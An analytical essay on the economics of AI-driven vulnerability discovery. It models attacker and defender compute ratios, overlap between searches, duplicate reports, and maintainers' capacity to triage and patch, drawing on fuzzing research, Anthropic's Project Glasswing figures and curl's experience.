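Security researchers knew that searching for bugs has diminishing returns before language models could do it. The standard automatic method was, and often still is, fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied how much extra machines help, using more than four years of processor time to fuzz almost 300 open-source programs with two leading fuzzers.

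One study found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. To find each additional bug within a day, a tester might have to double the number of machines again.

An attacker with ten times the defender's compute (r = 10) can find every vulnerability the defender knows about in a tenth of the time, so a search that takes the defender ten days takes the attacker one. This speed is dangerous if both start on the day a new version comes out, but it matters much less if the defender searches before release. The number of extra vulnerabilities the attacker finds grows only with the logarithm of r, as success rates did in AISI's tests.

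A small example shows where the exponential cost comes from, and when it stops. Imagine a program with 90 bugs. Each run of the search has a 1 in 10 chance of finding any given one of the first 30, a 1 in 100 chance for each of the next 30, and a 1 in 1,000 chance for each of the last 30. If runs are independent, the expected number of bugs found is:

| Runs | Bugs found | Gain from ten times as many runs |
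|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 29 |
| 100 | 52 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 0 |

Going from 10 runs to 100 adds about as many bugs as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes ten times as many additional runs. A defender with 100 runs is 27 bugs behind an attacker with r = 10. At the same ratio, a defender with 1,000 runs is only 11 behind, and once the defender has 10,000 runs, the attacker has nothing left to find. The side with more compute has the advantage until the defender has nearly exhausted the stock of bugs, so both of the expectations about compute introduced earlier can be right for the same program at different budgets.

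AI search probably follows this pattern too, though the evidence is thin. Böhme and Falk compared different budgets for the same fuzzer, while OpenAI's two runs used different models, so the two comparisons don't test the same thing. A better model makes individual bugs easier to find. It might raise the chance of finding a given bug from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, for example, and both sides would then find more for the same money. With the model fixed, the best clue is AISI's rule about doubling the token budget, which gives a curve shaped much like Böhme and Falk's.

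If the July run was on a curve like the one in the example, the better model accounts for even more of the increase in bugs found. In the example, going from 100 runs to 236, the same proportional increase as in spending between July and October, raises the number of bugs found from 52 to about 64. A similar 22% increase would have taken GPT-5.6 Sol from 166 bugs to only about 200. A direct test would run one model over the same code at several budgets and count the distinct bugs found at each.

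AI search might do better than fuzzing for two reasons. A fuzzer finds bugs mostly by chance, while a model can read the code and choose what to try next, so its later attempts need not repeat earlier ones. And a project that has searched only 7% of its code can spend more money on the rest, where returns should fall more slowly than on code it has already searched many times. This second reason also applies to fuzzing, and it holds only until all the code has been searched.

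### Small models and isolated code

A defender could do many more runs with the same compute if small models were good enough for most of them. AISLE, a security company, tested this on two bugs that Anthropic had used to show what Claude Mythos Preview could do. One gave an outsider full control of a file server running FreeBSD, a free operating system. The other was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that antirez chose as an example of a bug weak models cannot find. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and yielded several dozen findings besides that bug.

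AISLE gave small, cheap models the code that contained each bug. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models recognised the FreeBSD bug. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of Mythos Preview's input price.

Results on the OpenBSD bug varied more. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120b worked out the full chain of flaws in a single run and proposed essentially the real fix. But Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD bug, classified the OpenBSD code as safe. When Vidoc, another company, tested large models, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the bug in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. AISLE calls this unevenness a jagged frontier, meaning that no model is best at every task.

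Critics objected that AISLE had done the hardest part for the models by isolating the relevant code. One commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the task to looking for a needle among a couple of straws instead of in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the tests did not show that anyone could point a cheap model at a large codebase and find the same bugs.

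False alarms strengthen this objection. Another commenter on the LessWrong post counted 18 correct detections out of 18 in AISLE's results, but also 12 false alarms out of 18. Suppose 5 of a program's 1,000 functions are faulty. At these rates, a small model would flag all 5 along with about 663 sound ones. The stronger model would then have to read 668 functions instead of 1,000, so using the small model as a filter would save only a third of the work. Eighteen trials are too few to settle the true rate, however.

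AISLE answered by building nano-analyzer, a tool that searches a whole codebase without anyone picking out snippets for it. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool detected the FreeBSD bug in repeated tests, even with a model that used 3.6 billion parameters per token. AISLE already knew about that bug when it ran the tests, so the new bugs the tool found are better evidence. FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of them.

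AISLE has a commercial interest in the result. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that the company combines proprietary models with open ones it has trained further on its own security knowledge. But the security expert Phil Venables gave Axios a similar account, in which some companies panicked because they could not get Mythos Preview, then ran ordinary models such as GPT or Gemini on their own code and found plenty of vulnerabilities.

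Cheap open models therefore seem good enough to read all the code once and rank it by how suspicious it looks. The tests give much less reason to trust their yes-or-no judgments on particular pieces of code. A defender can make up for this by having a different model read whatever the first one cleared.

### A budget for a mid-sized project

For example, a project with 500,000 lines of code divides into about 900 areas of the size OpenAI used. In this example, the defender uses a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens for the first reading, and GLM-5.2 for everything else, at the $0.46 per million that AISI's estimate implies.

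| Step | Work | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all areas by suspicion | 500,000 lines, read several times with surrounding code | 60 million | $7 |
| Analyse the most suspicious fifth | 180 areas, 3 attempts each, 20 million tokens per attempt | 10.8 billion | $4,970 |
| Reproduce candidates | 100 candidates, 20 million tokens each | 2 billion | $920 |
| Rank by seriousness | 50 reproduced bugs, 10 million tokens each | 0.5 billion | $230 |
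| Total | | 13.4 billion | about $6,100 |

The token counts and the numbers of candidates and bugs are guesses. At OpenAI's rate of $241 per area, the same 180 areas would cost about $43,000, but that rate was for a much stronger model that also built exploits. A sensible defender would run the plan on 20 areas first and correct the estimates before paying for the rest.

Most companies and some volunteer projects can afford the search, but they may not have enough engineers to deal with the results. If checking each of the 50 reproduced bugs takes half a day, one engineer would need five weeks to check them all, before anyone has written a fix.

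An attacker with r = 10 has about $61,000 for the same project. That pays for 30 attempts on each of the 180 suspicious areas, with enough left to try each of the other 720 once. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of finding a particular bug, the defender has a 70% chance of finding it in three attempts, and the attacker is almost certain to find it in 30. If each attempt has a 1-in-30 chance, the defender's chance is 10% and the attacker's is 64%.

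The defender's next $6,600 could pay for four more attempts on each suspicious area, or for one attempt on each of the 720 areas that the first reading ranked lower. Four more attempts raise the chance of finding the harder bug from 10% to 21%, while one attempt on a lower-ranked area raises the chance of finding an easy bug there from zero to 33%. Unless the cheap model's ranking is very good, the defender should study every area once before studying any area a seventh time, because attackers with small budgets will also find easy bugs in neglected code.

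After that, routine searches cost little. If the project changes 10,000 lines a month, three attempts on each changed area cost about $500. The defender should also search older code that depends on the changed code, since a new function can make an old one unsafe.

The defender has to search the whole project again each time a clearly better open-weight model appears, because the new model can find bugs that earlier searches missed. The 948 bugs found in October were in a kernel that OpenAI had already searched in July, and many of them had presumably been there then. The defender needs to start on the day of the model's release if possible, because attackers can download it that day too.

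## Estimating what the attacker finds and the defender misses

Two searches of the same code with the same model do not find exactly the same bugs. In the earlier example of a program with 90 bugs, a defender and an attacker who make 100 runs each expect to find 52 bugs apiece. But each side misses some bugs by chance, so on average the attacker finds about 10 that the defender doesn't. If the defender fixes every bug it found, the attacker can still use only those 10 residual bugs.

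An attacker with 1,000 runs finds 79 bugs, of which about 28 are residual. Ten times the compute has raised its finds by half and nearly tripled its useful stock. In general,

residual bugs = attacker's finds × (1 − overlap)

Overlap here is the share of the bugs the attacker finds that the defender also finds. When overlap is high, the attacker may gain few usable bugs even by finding many more.

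### Why more searching may favour attack first and defence later

In 2004 Eric Rescorla questioned whether defenders should hunt for bugs at all. According to Ozment (2005), he argued that hunting hardly reduces the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities in a product, and that a well-meaning finder is unlikely to find the ones an attacker would have found. Rescorla was assuming that the overlap between what defenders and attackers find is close to zero.

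Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out when that stops being true. In their model a system has N vulnerabilities, and each side finds one per unit of effort until none are left. If the attacker spends A units and the defender D, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

E[S] = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. Suppose there are ten vulnerabilities and both sides spend the same amount. If each side finds one, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, the attacker expects 2.5, and if each finds nine, it expects 0.9 again. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the vulnerabilities, and helps the defender after that.

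The compute ratio that an attacker needs changes in the same way. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs r = 1.1 against a defender who has found one of the ten, but only 0.4 against a defender who has found five. The attacker needs 1.1 again against a defender who has found nine, and no ratio is enough once the defender has found all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. A complete wall is worth much more than twice as much as half a wall, because invaders can go around an incomplete one.

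Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new vulnerabilities, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. They report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, and that correlated discoveries favour the defender. They also suggest that highly optimised tools might overlap more in the bugs they find than people do. Two sides running the same AI model should be an extreme case of this.

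The argument returned in 2026 as a contrast between sparse and dense search. When finding bugs required scarce human experts, each side could examine only a little of the code, mostly in different places, so defenders missed nearly all the bugs that attackers found. AI can read whole codebases cheaply, which may let defenders search densely enough to find most of the bugs. On this view, defenders face a difficult transition but have the advantage afterwards.

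How much searching counts as dense depends on how many bugs there are. Aggarwal and Singh work at HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, in which firms pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, they recall the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are dense or sparse. Fixing one vulnerability is a real improvement if a program has six, but nobody will notice if it has 6,000. They think AI has shown that vulnerabilities are dense, which would put the turning point further away.

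### If all bugs are equally hard to find

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out the effort a side wastes on finding its own bugs again. To include it, suppose that a program has N bugs and that each unit of compute finds any given bug at the same small rate, λ. The chance that a defender with budget D misses a bug is then e^(−λD), and the chance that an attacker with budget rD finds it is 1 − e^(−λrD). Multiplying these gives the chance that the bug is residual, so the expected number of residual bugs is

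N · e^(−λD) · (1 − e^(−λrD))

The quantity λD measures how thoroughly the defender has searched. For a program with 1,000 bugs, the formula gives:

| λD | Share the defender finds | Residual, r = 1 | Residual, r = 10 | Residual, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10 | 94 | 626 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 86 | 572 | 905 |
| 1 | 63% | 233 | 368 | 368 |
| 3 | 95% | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

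At λD = 0.1, an attacker with ten times the defender's compute finds 572 bugs that the defender missed, while an attacker with equal compute finds 86. At λD = 3, the same advantage raises the number only from 47 to 50, because the defender has missed just 50 bugs and an attacker with equal compute already finds almost all of them.

If both budgets grow at a fixed ratio, the residual number peaks when λD = ln(1 + r)/r. With r = 1, the peak comes when the defender has found half the bugs, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. With r = 10, it comes when the defender has found only 21% of them. A defender with a much smaller budget than the attacker therefore starts to benefit from cheaper compute after finding a smaller share of the bugs, but the peak is higher, at 715 residual bugs rather than 250.

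Fifty residual bugs are still fifty too many if the attacker needs only one. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how long it takes to remove the last one. They write about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the mathematics also fits software bugs. If a defender has at least a probability ε of finding each remaining flaw in every round of testing, and its repairs work and last, then the chance that any of N flaws remains after t rounds is at most

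N · e^(−εt)

With ε = 10%, the defender needs 100 rounds to be 95% sure of having found all of 1,000 flaws, and 169 rounds for a million flaws. The attacker's budget doesn't appear in the bound, so a defender who can run enough rounds doesn't need to know r.

This guarantee holds only while the set of possible attacks stays fixed. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set grows without limit, the defender eventually covers each attack but never covers all of them at once. Much the same applies to a program that gains code with every release.

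### If some bugs are much harder than others

Real bugs vary enormously in difficulty. Suppose that as many bugs take between $100 and $1,000 to find as between $1,000 and $10,000, and so on in both directions. Each doubling of the budget then finds the same number of new bugs. Let c be the number found each time the budget grows 2.72-fold (by a factor of e, which keeps the formula simple). Adding up the residual bugs over all levels of difficulty gives

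residual = c · ln(1 + r)

The defender's budget cancels out here, so when both sides spend more at a fixed ratio, the number of bugs that the attacker finds and the defender misses stays the same. The defender finds some of the bugs it used to miss, but the attacker finds equally many harder ones that the defender still misses.

If doubling the budget finds 7 more bugs, c is about 10. An attacker with the same compute as the defender then finds 7 bugs the defender missed. One with 10 times the compute (r = 10) finds 24, and one with 100 times finds 47. This slow growth helps a defender with less compute, but 24 missed bugs still give an attacker many ways in.

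If the number of residual bugs varies randomly around this average (in a Poisson distribution), the chance that none remain is

(1 + r)^(−c)

With c = 10 and equal compute, the defender has about a one in a thousand chance of leaving the attacker nothing to find. For an even chance, it would need about fourteen times the attacker's compute. If c is only 0.1, doubling the compute ten times would turn up less than one new bug on average, and the defender has a 79% chance of leaving nothing even when the attacker has ten times its compute (r = 10). A defender with less compute therefore needs programs in which further searching finds almost nothing, which is one reason to remove unneeded code.

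The best evidence for this pattern comes from fuzzing. Böhme and Falk plotted additional vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines, and a straight line explained more than 97% of the variation. But some programs behaved differently. On Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of the program than 8 did in the same 45 minutes, which suggests the search was running out of things to find. On the library libxml2, progress sped up unexpectedly partway through, so c can change during a search.

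Böhme and Falk also imagine a defender who increases its machines a hundredfold, to 2.5 million, then finds and fixes five new critical bugs. They expect an attacker with a hundred times the defender's machines to find at most five more, and the formula above also gives five. For an attacker with twice the defender's machines, they put the chance of finding another critical bug at about 15% or less, while the formula gives about 70%.

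Luck explains part of the difference. Böhme and Falk count how many more bugs a bigger search finds, while the formula also counts bugs that the defender missed by chance and a separate search finds. But 15% seems low even under their own law. Five bugs over a hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, which would give a roughly even chance of finding at least one.

### Estimating the residual from the defender's own searches

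Both formulas follow from a simple rule. The attacker's residual bugs are as numerous as the new bugs the defender would find by adding the attacker's budget to its own. If S(D) is the number of bugs a search with budget D finds, then

residual = S((1 + r) · D) − S(D)

When runs are independent, it doesn't matter whether the attacker or the defender does the second batch. A defender can therefore estimate what an attacker with equal compute would find that it missed by repeating its whole search and counting the new finds. For r = 10 it would need ten more searches, which take more compute than it has, so it has to extrapolate.

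Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, show how much depends on the shape of the curve. They describe the rate of discovery after n attempts as C · n^(−α), where a larger α means that new bugs get harder to find more quickly. They give α as 2 to 4 for a simple kind of fuzzer and about 0.4 for the people taking part in a bug bounty. The even spread of difficulty described above corresponds to α = 1. Putting their curve into the rule gives very different prospects:

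| α | Effect on the residual of doubling both budgets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | grows by about half | participants in a bug bounty |
| 1 | stays the same | evenly spread difficulty |
| 2 | halves | simple fuzzing |

With α = 0.4 and r = 10, the attacker has about three times as many residual bugs as the defender has found in total. This ratio can't hold forever, because the number of bugs is finite, but Lohn and Jackson saw no sign of human searchers running out of bugs to find. They conclude that, for software searched before release, a fast method that soon exhausts what it can find may leave attackers fewer bugs than a more creative method that keeps finding new ones for years. The most useful thing a defender could learn about AI models is probably where they fall between these two kinds of method.

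Aggarwal and Singh recommend a method from wildlife biology for estimating how many bugs remain. A team searches, removes what it finds, and searches again with equal effort. If the two searches find n₁ and n₂ bugs, the estimated original stock is

N₀ = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

In their example, searches that find 80 and then 60 bugs imply a total of 320. But the formula assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, and a defender who relies on it can be badly misled. If two searches find 50 bugs and then 7, the formula estimates a total of 58, so only about one bug should be left. But if the bugs' difficulty is evenly spread, an attacker with r = 10 finds 24 bugs that the defender missed.

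Further searches can help to tell the two cases apart:

| Search | Finds if bugs are equally hard | Finds if difficulty is evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 |
| Second | 7 | 7 |
| Third | 1 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 |

These are averages, and with numbers this small, the result from one project could easily be misleading. Even when the true average is 4, a third search will find one bug or none about 9% of the time. Pooling results from many projects would give a more reliable estimate.

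### What the formulas leave out

The two residual formulas assume that each bug is equally hard for both sides to find, which requires both to use the same model and scaffold and to search the same code. They also assume that runs are independent, that the program doesn't change, and that every bug is equally useful to an attacker. The assumption that most favors the defender is that it immediately and correctly fixes every bug it finds.

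*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) drops that last assumption. In its model, exploits multiply over time, and their expected total stays finite only if their net growth rate is below both the rate at which the defender discovers vulnerabilities and the rate at which it patches them. At the start, exploits grow at 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and patching at 0.20, and the expected total is 34. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20, but it also raises the growth rate of exploits to 0.55. That is faster than discovery, so the expected total becomes infinite.

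Equal improvement on both sides has turned a manageable position into a hopeless one. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the reverse at high investment. The numbers are illustrative, and other starting values would give other results. Even so, a defender who is keeping up today can't rely on a constant r to stay safe.

Murphy and Stone (2025) object in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that systems are rarely static and that even bug fixes can introduce new vulnerabilities. Their main point is that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only defenders who invest. If a company counts on attackers ignoring it and never searches its own software, D is zero and every bug the attacker finds there is residual, however cheap the shared model has become.

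Considering bugs one at a time makes the defender's position look worse than it is, because some attacks need several vulnerabilities. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. If the defender independently finds and fixes each of an attacker's bugs with a probability of 60%, a single bug survives 40% of the time, but all four bugs in a particular set survive less than 3% of the time. Attackers can replace lost bugs from their stock, so this protection is weakest against those with the largest stocks.

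### One model at two budgets

Few public experiments show how much two searches with the same model overlap. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one on 15 open-source projects. Forty-five agents running Mythos Preview received the same instructions, and each had its own virtual machine. They could coordinate on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. Anthropic compared them with independent agents, also running Mythos Preview, that were each assigned a section of the projects' core code to search.

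The coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens. The independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. Only 12 vulnerabilities were on both lists.

If the attacker had run the larger search and the defender the smaller one, r would have been about 4.2, and the attacker would have had 254 residual vulnerabilities, with an overlap under 5%. The comparison is fairer within the core code where the independent agents worked, because about half of the larger search's 266 vulnerabilities were outside it. Within the core, the larger search found roughly 133, about 121 of them residual, and the overlap was 9%.

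The defender would not have been safe even if it had run the larger search. It would have used four times as much compute as the attacker and still missed 9 of the attacker's 21 finds.

The experiment best fits the early part of both models, when the search is still sparse. Anthropic reports that the coordinating agents found new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. If difficulty is evenly spread, the rate should fall steadily. If all vulnerabilities are equally difficult to find, it should fall as the undiscovered ones run out. Neither decline had appeared after 27 million tokens, a small budget for 15 projects, and a longer search might well show one.

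Compute alone can't explain the difference between the two searches. At the independent agents' rate, 4.2 times the tokens would have yielded about 87 vulnerabilities, but the coordinating agents found 133 in the core while also working elsewhere. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable in tokens per find within the core, and its figures work out to about 310,000 tokens per find for the independent agents and 200,000 for the coordinating ones. The coordinating agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of bug and chose where to look. Because both budgets and methods differed, the experiment can't show how much two identical searches would overlap. An inexpensive repeat with the same method on both sides would answer that.

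Coordination can make an attacker's effective advantage larger than r. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports a similar effect in fuzzing, where well-organised parallel machines sped up the search by a factor greater than the number of machines, even after accounting for the overhead of coordinating them. This conflicts with Böhme and Falk's assumption that a group of machines achieves at most the sum of what its members would achieve separately.

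Agents that behave alike have the opposite effect. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. If an attacker's copies are this similar, ten may find little more than three would, and the defender is more likely to have found the same things. An attacker can reduce this overlap by giving each copy different instructions.

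Low overlap between two methods' findings doesn't by itself make the second method worthwhile for a defender. The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens and found only 9 vulnerabilities that the coordinating search had missed. At its average rate, the coordinating search would have found about 64 more with the same number of tokens.

### Duplicate reports

Maintainers of open-source software see overlap directly when two people report the same bug. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, said in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most of the recent reports were correct. Duplicates were arriving daily, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

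In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a thread on a security mailing list, the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that different groups had reported the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Clemens Lang of Red Hat had seen duplicate reports during embargo periods. Slashdot reported that in May Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools. Under the kernel's new rules, people who report bugs found with AI should treat them as already public.

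Bagnall (2026), writing in the same thread, gives the nearest thing to a rate of duplicate reports. At Samba, a project that lets different operating systems share files, perhaps a third of valid security bugs were reported more than once. The invalid reports were all different, as far as Bagnall could tell, so a second independent report is some evidence that a bug is real, which helps with triage.

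Samba may still have many unreported bugs despite a duplicate rate of one third. If all its findable bugs were equally easy to find and reports arrived independently, that rate would imply that nearly half of them had no report yet. If some bugs are harder to find than others, the unreported share is probably larger, because duplicates come mostly from the easy ones. On the other hand, people stop reporting a bug once its fix is public, so the duplicate count misses some overlap.

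A company selling AI security analysis disputed the evidence in the thread, saying it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project without hearing that any were duplicates. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that overwhelmed maintainers may not answer, and gave more weight to what the people handling the reports said. Bachmeyer also pointed out that an attacker who finds the same bug will not report it. Duplicate reports therefore show how often honest searchers find the same bugs, and a defender has to assume that attackers using the same tools overlap with those searchers about as often.

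Older studies found much less overlap between human researchers. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of zero-day exploits. According to CyberScoop, others had discovered 0.87% of the vulnerabilities after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and possibly unusual.

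Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a rediscovery rate of 12.7% across their data, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Their figures come from disclosed vulnerabilities, while RAND started from ones a group had kept secret, so the two rates measure different things.

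Samba's figure of one third is not strictly comparable with either, but it is far above RAND's 0.87% for a similar period. Tarreau likewise reports that duplicates, once unknown, now occur daily. AI seems to have raised overlap considerably, at least for the bugs that current tools find easily.

### Attackers who search elsewhere

An attacker who knows that the defender runs the same model has a reason to search where the defender probably hasn't, such as old modules, rarely used features and outside libraries. Some open-source projects publish reports showing which parts of their code their fuzzers reach. Without trying to avoid anyone, Anthropic's coordinating agents still made about half their finds outside the area that the independent agents had to search.

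Suppose a program has 1,000 equally hard bugs, with 800 in the core four-fifths of its code and 200 in the rest. The defender uses all its compute on the core, reaching λD = 3 there, and misses about 40 bugs in the core and all 200 elsewhere. An attacker with ten times the compute who copies the defender's plan finds those 40. An attacker with no more compute than the defender who searches only the neglected fifth finds nearly all of the 200.

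Here the attacker gains more by searching different code from the defender than by spending any amount of extra compute on the same code. If the defender had spread the same budget evenly over the whole program, it would have left about 91 bugs in total instead of 240.

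## Confirming bugs and writing patches

The earlier estimates of the bugs left for an attacker to use assumed that the defender fixes every bug immediately and correctly. In practice, someone has to turn each bug report into a change that the software's maintainers accept. Compute speeds up some parts of that work far more than others.

| Step | What compute speeds up | What waits for people |
|---|---|---|
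| Reproduce the bug | Agents build the program and try to trigger the bug | Access to unusual hardware or private systems |
| Remove duplicates | Agents compare the causes behind different reports | Reports that other people hold under embargo |
| Judge severity | Agents try to build an exploit | Knowledge of how people really use the program |
| Write the patch | Agents draft one or several | Choices that change how the program behaves |
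| Test the patch | Machines rerun the reproducer and the project's tests | Deciding what the program should do where no test exists |
| Approve the patch | Agents summarise the change and the evidence | A maintainer has to read it and answer for it |

Removing duplicates is hard because one missing check can cause crashes in several places, and each crash looks like a separate bug. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's count of bugs reported to maintainers fell between October and November, mainly because many reports it had already sent turned out to duplicate its other findings.

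Large companies face a further delay, because a confirmed bug stays open until someone works out which team is responsible for the code. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide to running AI agents for defence, lists this wait as a common bottleneck.

### Project Glasswing's reports

The largest public record of this work comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, also covers the company's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 candidate bugs and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model's severity ratings were much less reliable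 than its bug reports.

By late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs, and maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed bugs. Several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Coopersmith (2026) quoted the totals for all severities on May 22 in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on November 2.

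| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Share confirmed on review | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The May share covers only bugs that the model rated high or critical, while the November share covers all severities, so the rise may not mean that the model improved. Both shares count a bug as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it.

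The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November, about a sixth of the total. They confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had been reported to maintainers. Some of the other 4,100 or so were duplicates, and many were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an independent check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. That gets reports out faster but leaves the triage to the maintainers.

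Waiting also wastes some of the review effort. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found 18 bugs in Anthropic's public records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably includes only the bugs that maintainers had already patched, 75 out of 530 at the time, so it leaves out the slow ones and understates how long patching takes.

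Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were recent, some projects fix bugs without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. By November, the newness of the reports could explain much less. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 bugs reported by May 22, about three-fifths of those bugs would still have been open more than five months later. Duplicates and unannounced fixes would lower that share by an unknown amount.

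### Triage at curl

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes the same work from the maintainers' side. Its author, Daniel Stenberg, leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In September 2025 the project was receiving three or four security reports a week, which seven experienced maintainers handled. Someone usually replied within an hour, but assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven.

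According to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of October 24, about ten reports a day arrived for several days in a row in October 2026. That is roughly twenty times the earlier rate.

By September 2026 the reports had also become more accurate, and maintainers were spending more time on each one. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, recalls AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened, but few reports were still like that. Maintainers can dismiss an invented crash quickly, but when the bug is real they have to work out whether anyone could use it to do harm. Once they have confirmed a vulnerability, the fix is usually quick, so a model that judges severity well would save curl more time than one that writes perfect patches.

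People have advised Stenberg to ignore anything an AI helped to write. He replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-assisted reports are usually correct, though far too wordy, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it leaves users exposed.

In November curl received a batch of reports from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. A single email claimed 45 vulnerabilities, with a reproducer for each and, in many cases, a patch. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

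| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% of the claimed vulnerabilities were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Anthropic's reviewers confirm 94% of the findings they check, and the gap between their figure and curl's 11% is mostly a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg says many AI-found bugs need combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and curl has been raising its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

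A project can't save time by ignoring its minor vulnerabilities. Most publicly known vulnerabilities get a CVE record, a standard identifier that other organisations use to decide what to update. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that if curl refuses a record for a genuine vulnerability, the person who reported it can appeal and someone else will issue one.

In late October curl's maintainers began handling all low and medium vulnerabilities in public, hoping that outsiders would help. According to *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), each suspected vulnerability is labeled as unassessed, and anyone can comment until the maintainers settle on a severity. Stenberg concedes that each report still takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit the flaw. The maintainers accepted that risk because they were close to their limit.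 *Daniel's week* of November 14 reports 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release.

### How well models write patches

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated patching in a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that searched open-source programs for planted bugs and patched them without human help. Together they found 54 of the planted bugs and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 bugs that nobody had planted, and patched 11.

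Zhang, Ji and colleagues built BountyBench, which tests agents separately on detecting, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. It uses 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid between $10 and $30,485 each. The agent receives a report describing the flaw in the Exploit and Patch tasks, but in the Detect task it gets little or no information and has to find a new flaw. The tested models date from early 2025.

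| Agent | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Three custom agents | 40–67.5% | 45–60% |

Zhang and colleagues also valued the completed tasks at what companies pay for such work. Together, the agents completed $47,821 worth of patching but only $5,855 worth of detection. In early 2025, patching a known flaw was easier than finding one, which helped defenders who had a list of known flaws. By late 2026, models could find flaws by the thousand, and the list had grown too long for people to work through.

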